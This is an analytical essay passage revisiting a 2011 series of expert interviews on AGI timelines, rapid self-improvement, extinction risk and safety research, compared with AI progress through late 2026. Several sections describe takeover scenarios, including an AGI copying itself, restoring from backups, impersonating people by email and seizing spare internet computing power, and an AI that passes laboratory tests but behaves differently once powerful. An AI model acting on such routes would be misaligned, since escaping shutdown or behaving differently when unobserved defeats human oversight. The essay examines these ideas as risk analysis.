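This is a much more confident forecast than the one he gave Kruel, which was 2018, 2028 and 2050. The middle dates almost agree, but he gave a 10 per cent chance of AGI coming after 2036 on the blog, and after 2050 in the interview. Legg may have chosen the mean and mode without working out what they implied, so his forecast is weak evidence of how sure he was, though it is good evidence that he expected AGI in the late 2020s.

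Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of them learned, and would solve simple problems it had not seen before. When that period ended in 2019, one reader found learned versions of each ability but no system that combined them. Others later pointed to Gato, a 2022 DeepMind system that used one network to play video games, describe pictures, chat and control a robot arm. By that standard, Legg's prediction was about three years too early. One reader thought researchers could have built such a system by 2019 if anyone had seriously tried.

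Legg has kept to his main forecast for an unusually long time. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028.

### The forecasts at the end of 2026

By early December 2026, nine of the fourteen 10 per cent dates in the table had passed. Loosemore's were the only 50 and 90 per cent dates to have passed, though Anderson's 50 per cent date was only a few weeks away. Whether the AI they predicted has arrived depends on which question they answered.

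Mathematics is the clearest case of the four skills, because few mathematicians in history have results comparable to those recently achieved with AI. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis was proved using AI. Minsky and Muehlhauser had both used proving it as an example of a goal that a dangerous machine might pursue. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, as GeekRadar (2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*.

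Programming is nearly as clear a case. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the horizon on its mostly software-based tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. A person who failed half of all day-long tasks would be an unreliable colleague, but most employers would accept that they could program.

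Science and engineering are more doubtful. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These figures might overstate the agents' ability, because researchers may hand over the tasks they expect to go well. Even at face value, 46 per cent is less than an employer would expect of a human researcher working alone on such short tasks.

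Kruel's final wording, "roughly as good as humans (or better, perhaps unevenly)", allows a machine to be much better at some of the four skills than at others, but not worse than people at any of them. On a strict reading, machines don't yet meet this standard, because they fall short in science and engineering. Someone who emphasizes "roughly" and compares machines with an average professional instead of a good one could reasonably say that they do. Machines are much further from passing Nilsson's test, since a large share of the jobs of 2012 consist of building, cleaning, cooking and caring for people. His 10 per cent date is still more than three years away.

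If progress continues at this rate, the AGI researchers will look like the better forecasters, since six of the eight put their 50 per cent year between 2027 and 2032. But some of them may be right about the date even though they expected AGI to be built differently. Wang was working on NARS, Özkural on a design by Ray Solomonoff, and Loosemore on a system modelled closely on human psychology. The machines that now prove theorems are mostly large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data. Since Wang required an AGI to work on roughly the same principles as the human mind, he might not count a language model as one, however much mathematics it proved.

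#### What one outcome can show

Loosemore gave a 90 per cent chance of AI with the four skills by 2025, and on a strict reading it did not come in time. This does not prove his estimate wrong, because events with a 90 per cent chance fail to happen one time in ten. If the machine arrives in 2028, Korb could likewise say that he had allowed a 10 per cent chance of its arriving by 2050. Testing a forecaster's percentages requires collecting many of that person's forecasts and checking whether about nine in ten of the 90 per cent predictions come true, but Kruel asked each person for only one 90 per cent date.

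The outcome can still show which forecast deserves more trust. Özkural gave a 40 per cent chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2025 and 2030, while Korb gave at most a 10 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2050. If it arrives by 2030, Özkural will have considered that outcome at least four times as likely as Korb did, so someone who had trusted the two equally should then favour Özkural's forecast by at least four to one. That would be considerable evidence, but not proof. The AGI researchers' eight dates would not count as eight separate successes, because they all concern the same event and most would be right or wrong together.

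Tromp's prediction about specialised tasks is easier to judge because he didn't qualify it. The same language models now write essays, plan holidays and debug programs, so his prediction failed within about a decade.

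## What the respondents said about rapid self-improvement and extinction

Kruel also asked how likely a human-level AI was to modify itself into a vastly superhuman machine within hours, days or five years, and how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. Muehlhauser linked the two, arguing that people would have little time to correct a machine that overtook them in a week. The answers do not follow that pattern. Nilsson and Loosemore expected very rapid improvement but saw little danger of extinction, while Legg was far more worried about extinction but did not know how fast a machine could improve.

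| Respondent | Hours | Days | Under 5 years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson | 5% | 50% | 90% | 0.01% this century |
| Finin | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Rohrer | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Hayes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anderson | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Carrier, for an AI built at once | near 0 | near 0 | 33% or more | about 10⁻²⁰ or less, if involuntary |
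| Demski, if the AI gains no computing power | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 | about 0.1% |
| Demski, if it does | 1% | 5% | 90% | (same estimate) |
| Loosemore | near certain | near certain | near certain | rejected the question |
| Özkural | no figure | no figure | 10% | no figure |
| Gacs | rejected the scenario | rejected the scenario | rejected the scenario | about 1% |
| Loveland | no figure | no figure | no figure | 95% eventually |
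| Legg | no figure | no figure | no figure | 5% to 50% within a year of human-level AI |

Finin gave his answers as probabilities, so his 0.01 means 1 per cent. Littman gave similar figures for self-improvement, near zero for hours and days and 1 per cent for five years. Others answered in words. Bentley said it wouldn't happen, and Levesque called the chances "good", because a machine with human-level intelligence should learn what people know faster than people do.

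### Why many respondents expected slow improvement or none

Hayes argued that learning makes people "more informed, but not more intelligent", and that the same is true of machines. He said a learning program is still the same program after it learns something, and that nobody had ever demonstrated useful self-modification. Carrier similarly wrote that an internet connection could give a machine more knowledge, but that to become smarter it would need new software or circuits, which someone has to design, test and debug.

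The distinction is less sharp than Hayes made it sound. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, given only the rules of chess, went from moving at random to playing better than any human, with no change to its learning program. It played just as well whether we say it had become more intelligent or only better informed. A machine as good at programming as its makers could also write a better learning program. Hayes showed that learning is different from redesign, but he gave no reason why a machine could not do the redesigning.

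Littman argued that intelligence requires experimenting with the world, so a machine cannot get much smarter just by examining itself. Tromp likewise expected self-modification to need plenty of real-life interaction, and Plaisted thought the machine would need robots that could build or alter hardware. This argument is strong for medicine or engineering, where someone has to treat patients or build bridges to see what works, but weaker for AI research, where experiments on new learning programs take place inside computers.

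Such experiments still take time. Suppose each round of redesign, training and testing takes three months and makes the next machine 20 per cent more capable. The first round would still be under way after five days, but five years would allow twenty rounds and make the machine 1.2²⁰, or about 38, times as capable. Littman was therefore probably right about hours and days, but his argument does not justify a figure as low as 1 per cent for five years.

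Anderson gave a probability of 0.00 for every period. She thought that intelligence is mainly for prediction, and that everyday life is too complex for any machine to predict much better than people do. More processing power would not change this, she thought, and a world full of competent machines would be even harder to predict. But a machine can design better chips or algorithms without predicting everyday life, and a small advantage can be worth a lot if it is used many times. Someone with a 51 per cent chance of winning each of 10,000 even-money bets has about a 98 per cent chance of finishing ahead. If competent machines did make the world harder to predict, this would hamper people at least as much as machines.

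Orseau compared the problem to improving a human brain copied onto a computer. He expected slow progress, because natural selection would probably have found any easy improvement by now. But this argument leaves out the constraints on evolution. A brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through the birth canal, and until very recently, skill at writing software gave people no reproductive advantage. Korb thought rapid improvement would follow if people understood intelligence well enough to design the machine, but might never happen if they only recorded a brain in fine detail.

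### Faster computers and better programs

Loosemore was nearly certain of rapid improvement unless the builders used "dumb techniques". He expected a substantially better machine immediately after the first human-level one, since engineers could at least raise its clock speed. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in about nine hours.

The time needed for experiments, which Littman raised, limits how much this would help. If 90 per cent of a research project is thinking and 10 per cent is waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project only about ten times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Loosemore's machine might design hundreds of experiments in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait for the results.

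Özkural doubted that speed would help so much, even with pure thinking. He wrote that an exponential increase in speed may bring only a linear increase in intelligence, if intelligence is measured by the complexity of the solutions a machine can find. When a machine searches blindly through possible programs, each extra bit of length doubles the number it has to check, so a computer a thousand times faster can reach programs only about ten bits longer. But human engineers do not search blindly, and a thousand of them accomplish far more than one without any of them becoming cleverer.

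Özkural still expected a human-level AI to become 20 to 30 times faster in five years simply because its owners would move it to newer computers. That would require computers to double in speed roughly every year. If they doubled every two years, the gain would be less than sixfold. His 10 per cent figure was for a machine a thousand times faster than a person.

Demski's figures depend almost entirely on hardware. He thought that a human-level AI confined to its original computers would not become massively superhuman within five years, but that it probably would if it copied itself or otherwise gained processing power. In his answer about extinction, he gave a 90 per cent chance that a machine would work out how to use spare computing power on the internet. His two numbers imply a chance of about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, that such a machine would become massively superhuman within five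 years. He may have meant the internet estimate to apply only to a machine with long-term goals of its own, which he thought unlikely. But the owners of a useful machine would have good reason to buy it more computers.

Carrier's answer depended on when the first human-level AI was built. If it were built immediately, he thought, it would have to wait for people to make circuits and supply power, so improvement would take years. If it were built fifty years later, when all this could happen in a single room, he gave at least a 90 per cent chance of a leap within days. If he was right, people would have more time to react to an AI that arrived early, and respondents who expected one in 2030 were imagining a quite different situation from those who expected one in 2200.

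In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber called the chance of a leap within hours or days "high for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own group's mathematical work seemed close to achieving it. That work included the Gödel machine, a design he published in 2003. This program can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for improvements, once it has proved that the change will help it reach its goals with the computing power it has.

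In theory the design is optimal, apart from a fixed delay at the start. One reader replied that a fixed delay can still be impossibly long. A blind search through all possible 1,000-bit proofs might have to check 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them, about 10³⁰¹. Schmidhuber acknowledged that the delay matters for many real problems. The proof of optimality is therefore poor evidence that a practical machine was only decades away.

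Legg thought the human team that understood a human-level AI would probably scale it up to something significantly superhuman, and that the machine would then improve itself. He wrote that "we just don't know" how fast progress would be after that. It could be very fast, or it could be impossible if even the best algorithms gained little from extra computing power.

### What happened when AI began to help build AI

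By late 2026 AI companies could measure some of what the respondents had guessed about. If the time horizons METR reported kept doubling every 3.6 months, a model's horizon would grow by about 3 per cent in five days and about 100,000-fold in five years. The trend may not last that long, and a time horizon does not measure general intelligence. But at a rate like this, a machine could easily pass Kruel's test for five years even if it failed his test for days.

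OpenAI estimated that the share of short research tasks its agents completed without help doubled between March and October 2026, so AI was taking on more of the work of building its successors. But the agents still could not complete most of those tasks alone. The estimates count finished tasks and do not measure how much faster the research went as a result.

Hayes's argument looks weakest in light of this. Agents that do research tasks are already helping people build the next AI, so his claim about what learning can do for a single program hardly matters. Littman's argument has held up better. OpenAI's agents were good at monitoring training runs, but monitoring a run does not make it finish sooner. Anderson had written that programming is 1 per cent understanding programming and 99 per cent understanding the reality behind the specification. The coding results that METR reported count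 against this, though a test with a clear specification leaves out much of the understanding she meant.

So far, Legg's description has been the most accurate, because people and machines are improving AI together. The immediate leap Loosemore described has not happened, but that does not yet prove him wrong. On a strict reading of Kruel's question, AI still falls short of people in science and engineering, so the five-year period in the question may not have begun.

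*My AI Opinions*, a more recent essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, forecasts how long AI will take to go from the human range to superhuman. It gives a 25 per cent chance of less than one year, 50 per cent of less than four and 75 per cent of less than ten. This is slower than Nilsson's forecast of 90 per cent within five years but much faster than most of Kruel's respondents expected. The essay's main argument is that AI took only a few years to go from below a child's level to an expert's in many fields, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller.

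The essay mentions chess and Go as examples. In Go, a program first beat a professional in an even game in 2015 and beat the world's top player in 2017. In chess, a program first beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988 and beat the world's top player in 1997. Both games have clear rules and an undisputed winner, which let programs practise easily. Much research has neither, so going from professional level to surpassing the best researchers could take longer.

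### Why most respondents thought extinction unlikely

Hayes called the idea of extinction by AI "ludicrous". Bentley considered a pot plant more likely than AI to take over the world. He thought only stupid AI was dangerous, because people might rely on it too much and die by accident. One of the anonymous experts whom Kruel paraphrased feared that people would lose their mental abilities by letting AI solve their problems, as some had already forgotten how to use a map because of GPS.

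Plaisted expected people to worry enough about misuse to take precautions. Anderson thought people could always switch off a dangerous machine, if necessary with pitchforks and ten copies of the previous year's AI. Orseau thought people would fight back, for example with electromagnetic pulses that destroy electronics, and that the machine would avoid that risk unless it had a lot to gain.

Orseau also gave the best answer to Anderson. He said an AGI would be very hard to lock up or destroy because it could copy itself, restore itself from backups and send emails in other people's names. He thought it might become more powerful than humanity without being more intelligent. His optimism depended on people taking the problem seriously, and he imagined excited owners of a new AGI saying, "hey look, it can drive the tank".

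Gacs put the probability of human extinction near 1 per cent because he thought machines that had made people irrelevant would have no need to eradicate them completely. He admitted that people have driven many species extinct without wanting to, by using the land where those species lived, but he expected at least some humans to find ways to survive for a few more centuries.

Özkural, who wouldn't give a number, thought a machine's goals mattered most. A machine whose only goal was to learn as much as possible might, he thought, take over the solar system to build more computers. He therefore advised against building fully autonomous machines. He saw no need for them, since a program without goals of its own could solve scientific problems on request.

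#### Different kinds of extinction

Loveland's 95 per cent, the highest figure in the table, included a future in which humans gradually evolve into artificial life, so it was not really a prediction of disaster. He thought people were safe from an AI takeover this century. Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, but he thought their survival would be up to their "robot masters", who might keep some of them around and even settle them on new planets.

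Carrier gave at least a 90 per cent chance that humans would voluntarily replace themselves with a new kind of being, most likely around the year 3000. His tiny figure covered only involuntary extinction. He distinguished two kinds of badly made AI. One would have more power than its makers intended and might kill many people, but humans would regain control. The other could stop humans from taking its power away, and he gave it a 33 to 67 per cent chance of killing everyone if it were created. He put the chance of anyone creating it below 10⁻²⁰, because it would depend on power stations and servers that people could shut down, and they would notice if it tried to build its own.

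Carrier's argument is reasonable, but it doesn't justify that much confidence. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that he has overlooked something, and the risk in that case is one in a thousand, then the total risk is at least one in a billion, a hundred billion times his figure. A reader also noticed that his low figure for the first kind of AI was close to true by definition, since he had described it as the kind people would defeat.

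#### Demski's five conditions

Demski showed how he reached his estimate. He described a scenario in which the chance of extinction would be "quite high", and guessed a probability for each condition:

- The machine has long-term goals of its own (0.1).
- Nobody has socialised it (0.1).
- It finds spare computing power on the internet (0.9).
- It has a goal that is very bad for humans (0.5).
- It has no equally capable rivals (0.1).

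The product is 0.00045, which he rounded up to 0.001 to allow for other scenarios. In his first version, he mistakenly multiplied by an extra 0.1, which made the total ten times too low. A reader pointed out the mistake.

The result depends heavily on the three guesses of 0.1. If each were 0.5, the product would be 125 times larger, or about 5.6 per cent. The conditions are also unlikely to be independent, because a machine that nobody has socialised is more likely to have bad goals. Demski himself wondered whether he had been looking for reasons to lower the risk and multiplying them together until it seemed small. Dividing one scenario into enough steps and ignoring other scenarios can make a disaster look unlikely.

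### Nilsson's figures

Nilsson's answers puzzled several LessWrong readers, because he was so confident of rapid improvement and so unworried about extinction. He gave a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2100, and a 90 per cent chance that it would become superhuman within five years. Together these imply about an 81 per cent chance of superhuman AI this century. He gave extinction a chance of 0.01 per cent, or one in 10,000. If only superhuman AI could cause it, then

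*P*(extinction given superhuman AI) = 0.0001 ÷ 0.81 ≈ 0.00012,

or roughly one chance in 8,000.

This calculation assumes that the second 90 per cent is conditional on human-level AI having arrived, which is what Kruel asked. But Nilsson wrote that he took the question to mean "sometime during this century", so he may have meant the overall chance of superhuman AI by 2100, which would make the answer one in 9,000. The calculation also ignores the possibility that human-level AI arrives late in the century and becomes superhuman only after 2100. If weaker AI could also cause extinction, superhuman AI accounts for only part of the 0.01 per cent, and the risk from it is smaller still.

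The other assumption is that 0.01 per cent was Nilsson's overall chance of extinction by AI this century. Kruel had asked how likely extinction was if someone made AI badly, but Nilsson answered for "the current century" and did not mention the condition. If he was still assuming that condition, his figure was already the risk from badly made AI and does not need to be divided by 0.81. The risk is not much above one in 8,000 on any of these readings.

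One reader defended the low figure by pointing out that Nilsson was thinking about jobs. He had applied his employment test even to superhuman intelligence, and machines that handle orders for an office supplier have the goal of filling those orders, not of covering the world in paperclips. The employment test also makes his 90 per cent for rapid improvement more plausible, because a machine might go from doing 80 per cent of human jobs to nearly all of them without becoming godlike. But machines that could do nearly all human jobs could run power stations, laboratories and armies. Nilsson may have expected the safety work he recommended to succeed, but he did not say so. Without an explanation, one in 8,000 is hard to justify for a technology that did not yet exist.

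### Why the extinction figures have no useful average

Kruel's final question, as XiXiDu worded it, was how likely AI is to wipe out humanity if someone creates a self-modifying AI that nobody has proved safe. The answer is a *conditional* probability because it assumes that someone creates such an AI. An *unconditional* probability of extinction by AI also depends on how likely that is. Nilsson seems to have given an unconditional figure, and Finin, who wrote only "0.001", probably gave a conditional one.

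Averaging conditional and unconditional probabilities together can make forecasters who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will build a dangerous AI, and a 10 per cent chance that it would then kill everyone. If one reports the conditional probability of extinction, 10 per cent, and the other reports the unconditional one, 1 per cent, the average is 5.5 per cent, which is neither forecaster's estimate of either probability.

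Converting a conditional answer into an unconditional one requires knowing how likely the respondent thought the condition was. Legg gave a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050 and, if it was badly made, a 5 to 50 per cent chance of extinction within about a year. He never said how likely he thought it was to be badly made. If he put that at 50 per cent, which is only a guess, his overall estimate of the risk by about 2051 would be between 2.25 and 22.5 per cent, at least 225 times Nilsson's.

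Even conditional answers from different people should not simply go into an average. Suppose Ana thinks the dangerous machine is 90 per cent likely and has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. Ben thinks it is 1 per cent likely and has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The average of their conditional answers is 25.5 per cent. But someone who trusts them equally beforehand should trust Ana much more once the machine exists, because she expected it and Ben did not. The correct figure is then

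(0.9 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 + 0.01) ≈ 0.015,

or about 1.5 per cent. To do this with Kruel's respondents, one would need to know how likely each of them thought the machine was, and he did not ask.

The condition was also vague. Demski pointed out that people had already created self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe, with few bad consequences. He decided that Kruel must have meant only AI of roughly human level. Respondents who read the condition differently were giving probabilities for different kinds of AI.

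### Shane Legg on extinction, then and later

Kruel asked Legg an unusual version of the question, about "negative" consequences, defined as human extinction, and "extremely negative" ones, defined as human suffering. Legg thought prolonged suffering was quite unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would probably do so efficiently. He expected humans to die out eventually, with technology likely playing some part, but saw a big difference between this happening within a year of human-level AI and within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

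He also called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease close behind. This ranking is more informative than his percentages, because their tenfold range mostly reflects uncertainty. Treating the midpoint, 27.5 per cent, as his real opinion would be a mistake.

One LessWrong reader objected that a superintelligence would keep some humans because it would value history and because humans might help it understand any aliens it met later. This is possible, but it depends on the machine's goals. It could also decide that good records were enough, and keeping a few humans would not save everyone else.

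Legg's interview attracted more attention as DeepMind grew. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg*, a summary of a January 2017 Business Insider article, described him as the leader of DeepMind's safety work, which included a "big red button" to stop machines from behaving in unwanted ways. The summary quoted his 2011 remarks about extinction but left out his estimate that the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI might be as high as one in two.

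In May 2023 Legg signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024), about 300 AI experts signed it. The statement gives no probability or date, so his signature does not show how likely he thought extinction was or when he thought it might happen.

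## Whether the respondents wanted safety research before AGI

In 2011, Kruel asked Legg whether it was important to make AI "provably friendly to us and our values" before attempting AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he doubted that they could make one safe in advance. He still wanted much more money for reducing the risks. Several other respondents who sounded opposed to safety research also objected to only part of Kruel's question.

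### Three questions in one

Kruel asked in one question whether safety matters, whether anyone can prove that an AI is safe, and whether this work must come before the attempt to build one. Littman and Hayes both answered no, for different reasons. Littman rejected only the proof, which he thought impossible since humans are not provably friendly either, so his answer should not be counted as opposition to safety research. Hayes thought the work was unnecessary because he expected machines to have no feelings about people. Finin wrote only "No", so he could have meant that the proof was impossible or that the work was unnecessary.

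Below the question, Kruel added an "explanatory remark" that was really a fourth question, about how much money it would take to reduce the risks. Rohrer's complete answer, "No more", seems to respond to that fourth question. A LessWrong reader thought the options looked loaded, because they included three sizes of "more" but only one "less".

Some respondents wrote enough to separate the three questions.

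| Respondent | Does safety matter? | Can anyone prove an AI safe? | Must safety work come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosemore | Yes | Yes, without much difficulty | Yes |
| Korb | Yes | Little is provable outside mathematics | Yes |
| Orseau | Yes | Doubtful | Before release |
| Legg | Yes | No direct answer | Only some of the theory can |
| Demski | Yes | Perhaps not | No, alongside |
| Nilsson | Yes | No answer | No, alongside |
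| Wang | Yes | No | No |
| Bentley | No | No answer | No |

Seven of these eight thought safety mattered, but only Loosemore and Korb clearly wanted the work done first.

Korb was answering Kruel's later question about researching the risks, which Gyrodiot reproduces. In it, Kruel no longer mentioned proof, but he still combined whether the research was important with whether it should come before AGI. Of the people interviewed on LessWrong, only Korb, Tromp, Dyer and Anderson answered this question. None of them objected that proof was impossible, and all four wrote about how dangerous the machines would be, which was what Kruel wanted to know.

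### Objections to proof

Franklin's entire answer was that proofs occur only in mathematics. Pape agreed, and added that flying would be much safer if people could prove anything about real machines. Loveland also thought nobody could do it, but said it was important to try.

In *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3*, Wang asked what would have happened if someone had told the Wright brothers to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. Hall compared the demand to forbidding any baby to be born until someone proves from its DNA that it will never sin.

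Pape overstated his case. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, meets its specification, provided the hardware and a few other parts work correctly. The proof required an exact specification, and nobody has one for "friendly to us and our values". Hall said that even defining friendliness to the human race was a "pipe dream". The lack of a specification is a better objection than Franklin's, because it explains why a proof about an operating system does not lead to a proof about an AGI's morals.

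One reader thought Hall should have compared the demand to a proof that someone is not a sociopath. This reader was not especially worried about an AI that occasionally lied or stole, as long as it felt something like remorse. Other readers doubted the claim that a DNA test for sociopathy already existed, but the first reader had a point, since ruling out the worst kinds of mind is a more modest aim than guaranteeing perfect behaviour.

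Orseau suggested another modest aim, which he called "provably epsilon-friendly", where epsilon is a very small chance that the AI does not always stay friendly. He was unsure whether anyone could prove even this. Without a proof, engineers would have to estimate the chance by testing. To be 95 per cent confident that an AI misbehaves in fewer than one trial in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.

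The trials would also have to resemble real use, and Orseau told a story that illustrates why this is difficult. Someone walking in remote woods meets a big stranger who follows, pokes and insults them for hours. The walker has a button that would make the stranger vanish painlessly, without a trace or legal trouble. Orseau guessed that most people would be highly tempted to press it, though they would more firmly refuse to use a gun. He concluded that morality might depend on how much power one has. If so, an AI could pass all 3,000 trials in a laboratory, where it lacks such power, and behave differently once it has it. Orseau still hoped that people would test an AGI under stressful conditions before releasing it.

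Loosemore was the only respondent who thought the proof would be easy. He called the work "absolutely essential" and said that the Singularity Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found it impossible only because they were fixated on the wrong techniques. But he also claimed that no machine with unstable motives could become generally intelligent. If that is true, unsafe designs would fail by themselves, and safety work beforehand seems unnecessary.

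### Too early to start

Cohen, Uther and Plaisted thought AGI was too far away for the problem to be urgent. Cohen wrote that people could build only highly specialised assistants, which left humans in control and making the ethical decisions. He did not think researchers could go further until they had solved vision, language and reasoning. Uther thought friendliness was a worthwhile subject for a few researchers. He also pointed to ethical problems that did not depend on superintelligence, such as those raised by military drones.

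Plaisted had long asked himself questions like Kruel's, and was surprised that other people were not more concerned. He was not worried yet himself, but he wanted robots to have some kind of ethical system, and thought their designers would have to understand them well enough to be sure the robots could not get around it.

Whether it is too early to start safety research depends on how far away AGI is and how long the research takes. If AGI is 40 years away, researchers can wait 30 years to start work that takes 10, but they are already late to start work that takes 50. None of the three estimated how long the research would take, and the understanding Plaisted wanted does not sound quick to acquire.

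### Safety work alongside AI research

Demski thought it was impossible to solve safety before intelligence, because designing a safe system includes designing the system itself. He wanted researchers to think about both at once and aim to reduce risk, since proving safety might be impossible or might not be the best way to reduce risk. He would have given half the military budget to AI research and the other half to NASA and particle physicists. Within AI, he wanted moderately more spent on safety, which "almost no one" was working on.

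Legg granted in his interview that some theoretical problems could be tackled early, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. A reader objected that trying to understand AGI is not the same as trying to build one. Researchers could study a class of designs, check that it was safe, and only then start building within it. Legg also warned that extra money might make things worse, since he thought the main obstacle was cultural. He expected the study of AGI risk to remain fringe until people took seriously the idea of seeing AGI in their lifetimes.

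Nilsson wanted to spend a "little more" money on safety immediately, then "much" more and finally "vastly" more as AGI came closer. This schedule suits a problem whose urgency nobody can yet judge, but it works only if people can tell how close AGI is. Nilsson estimated an even chance that a human-level AI would become superhuman within days, so the last and largest stage would have to be finished before human-level AI arrived.

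Tromp thought safety research became more important as computers gained control over industry, medicine, the economy and infrastructure, and he saw little risk while they only assisted the humans in charge. It is much easier to see whether a hospital or power grid has handed its decisions to a machine than to see how far away AGI is. However, a machine could become dangerous before anyone officially put it in charge.

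Korb set the strictest condition. He called the risks "the key issue in the ethics of AI" and said the research might have to stop without a good case for going ahead. He added that part of that case could be that unethical projects were under way and likely to succeed, though he believed no project was near success. Every laboratory that distrusts its rivals can use this exception to justify going faster, which then gives its rivals the same justification.

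### Why working on safety first might not help

Gacs and Schmidhuber doubted that anyone could enforce a rule that safety research come before AGI, because too many people would be building AI. Gacs wrote that governments could not regulate AI as they regulate research on infectious bacteria. He said people were handing decisions to smart machines day by day to gain an advantage, so AI was not a separate project that someone could keep in a laboratory.

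Gacs had made up a story about this almost forty years earlier. At the start of a third world war, the American and Soviet governments both consult their computers. The American computer recommends dropping the first bomb on the Pentagon, and the Soviet computer recommends dropping it on the Kremlin. The Americans have enough common sense to ignore the advice, but the more disciplined Soviets obey. The advice was correct for both sides, so the Soviets win the war, and machines rule from then on. Gacs did not explain why the advice was correct, but the story needn't be plausible to make his point that people who insist on understanding a machine before trusting it may lose to people who don't.

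In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber answered Kruel with a passage from one of his papers, according to which attempts to ensure that all AIs are provably friendly seem "doomed". He expected someone to publish the code of a self-improving AI that would accept any utility function. Many users would then give their copies different goals, often in conflict with human ones. The copies that won the struggle for resources would decide afterwards which values counted as good. Unlike Franklin's objection, this one would apply even if someone had proved a particular design safe, because other people could still build a different one.

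A reader agreed with the prediction but was shocked that Schmidhuber did not add that nobody should publish such code. The reader suspected that refusing to publish was "literally unthinkable" in academia.

Demski had already faced this question a few years earlier, when he was looking for the correct logic to serve as a foundation for reasoning. He emailed Yudkowsky, who wanted to speak by phone before they worked together. On the call, Yudkowsky explained the danger of AI and asked whether Demski would publish the logic if he found it. Demski said yes, which ended the idea of a collaboration. He then wrote out an estimate of the risk to check whether he was being rational. It came out "just barely" in favour of continuing his work, and he set a date after which continuing would be too dangerous. Secrecy could at best have given people more time, since others might find the same logic, and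 that time would have been useful only if someone used it to work on safety.

### Respondents who saw no need

A reader of the third batch sorted the replies that rejected the question into three popular kinds: everything will be fine by default, nobody can guarantee safety so there is no point in trying, and too much worry would deprive people of useful things. The reader considered all three mistaken. Wang gave a version of the third when he asked whether humans would have done better without fire. The reader answered this kind of argument by saying that such inventions had not threatened humanity's existence. Demski and Legg fit none of the three kinds, since they thought safety was worth working on but could not come first.

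Bentley argued that humans are "the ultimate in killers", so any computer with some intelligence would be friendly rather than get in their way. The threat of being killed would restrain a machine only as long as humans were stronger than it. Anderson thought research on the risks was "not very important". She argued that to improve itself, a machine would have to understand what makes something better at understanding, which few humans do, so she expected progress to be slow and easy to control.

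Özkural wanted only machines without goals of their own, so he saw little need to make them friendly, and he pointed out that one person's friend is another's enemy. In the comments on his interview, he asked why anyone would want a robot bartender that could solve general relativity problems while cleaning glasses. A reader replied that keeping a human in control of every decision is too slow, so many machines would become at least partly autonomous. Özkural was right that a bartender needs no physics, but companies also want machines to run factories and trade shares, and those machines work better if they are both intelligent and fast.

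Dyer thought the important distinction was whether robots could reproduce. Apart from robots made for war, he thought those that did not copy themselves were probably not very dangerous. People could shut down a robot factory as long as they controlled its energy and materials. Robots that could set up and supply new factories, much as half the bees in a hive leave to build another, would be a more serious problem. This reasoning applies less well to software, which can copy itself without a factory.

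### AI compared with other dangers

Early on, Kruel also asked whether the risks from AI outweighed other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology. Most respondents who compared them ranked another risk above AI, and Legg was unusual in ranking AI first.

- **War and terrorism:** Nilsson thought terrorists with nuclear weapons were a greater risk than AI this century. Demski was most worried about another world war.
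- **Climate:** Hayes was most concerned about global warming. Nilsson, Demski and Uther also put it above AI.
- **Disease:** Rohrer named new variants of existing viruses and bacteria. Uther found developments in biology much more worrying than AI, but Nilsson believed technology could protect people from new viruses.
- **Nanotechnology:** Hayes thought it could transform the physical environment in a way that AI could not. Demski ranked it low, because living cells are already close to the best possible self-copying machines and ordinary biological weapons would be easier to make.

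Levesque thought that if people survived the dangers from climate and microbiology, surviving AI would be comparatively easy. Pape had no idea how to compare such risks. Cohen expected people to destroy their universities, and with them the research that could produce intelligent machines, before ruining the planet.

These rankings do not all measure the same thing. Kruel had also asked which risk of extinction most threatened the respondent's personal long-term goals. Hayes chose global warming, which he thought might end the present civilisation but did not expect to make humans extinct. One LessWrong reader complained that people treat very bad events as if they were as bad as extinction. Another answered that some people care almost as much about the death of half of humanity as about extinction.

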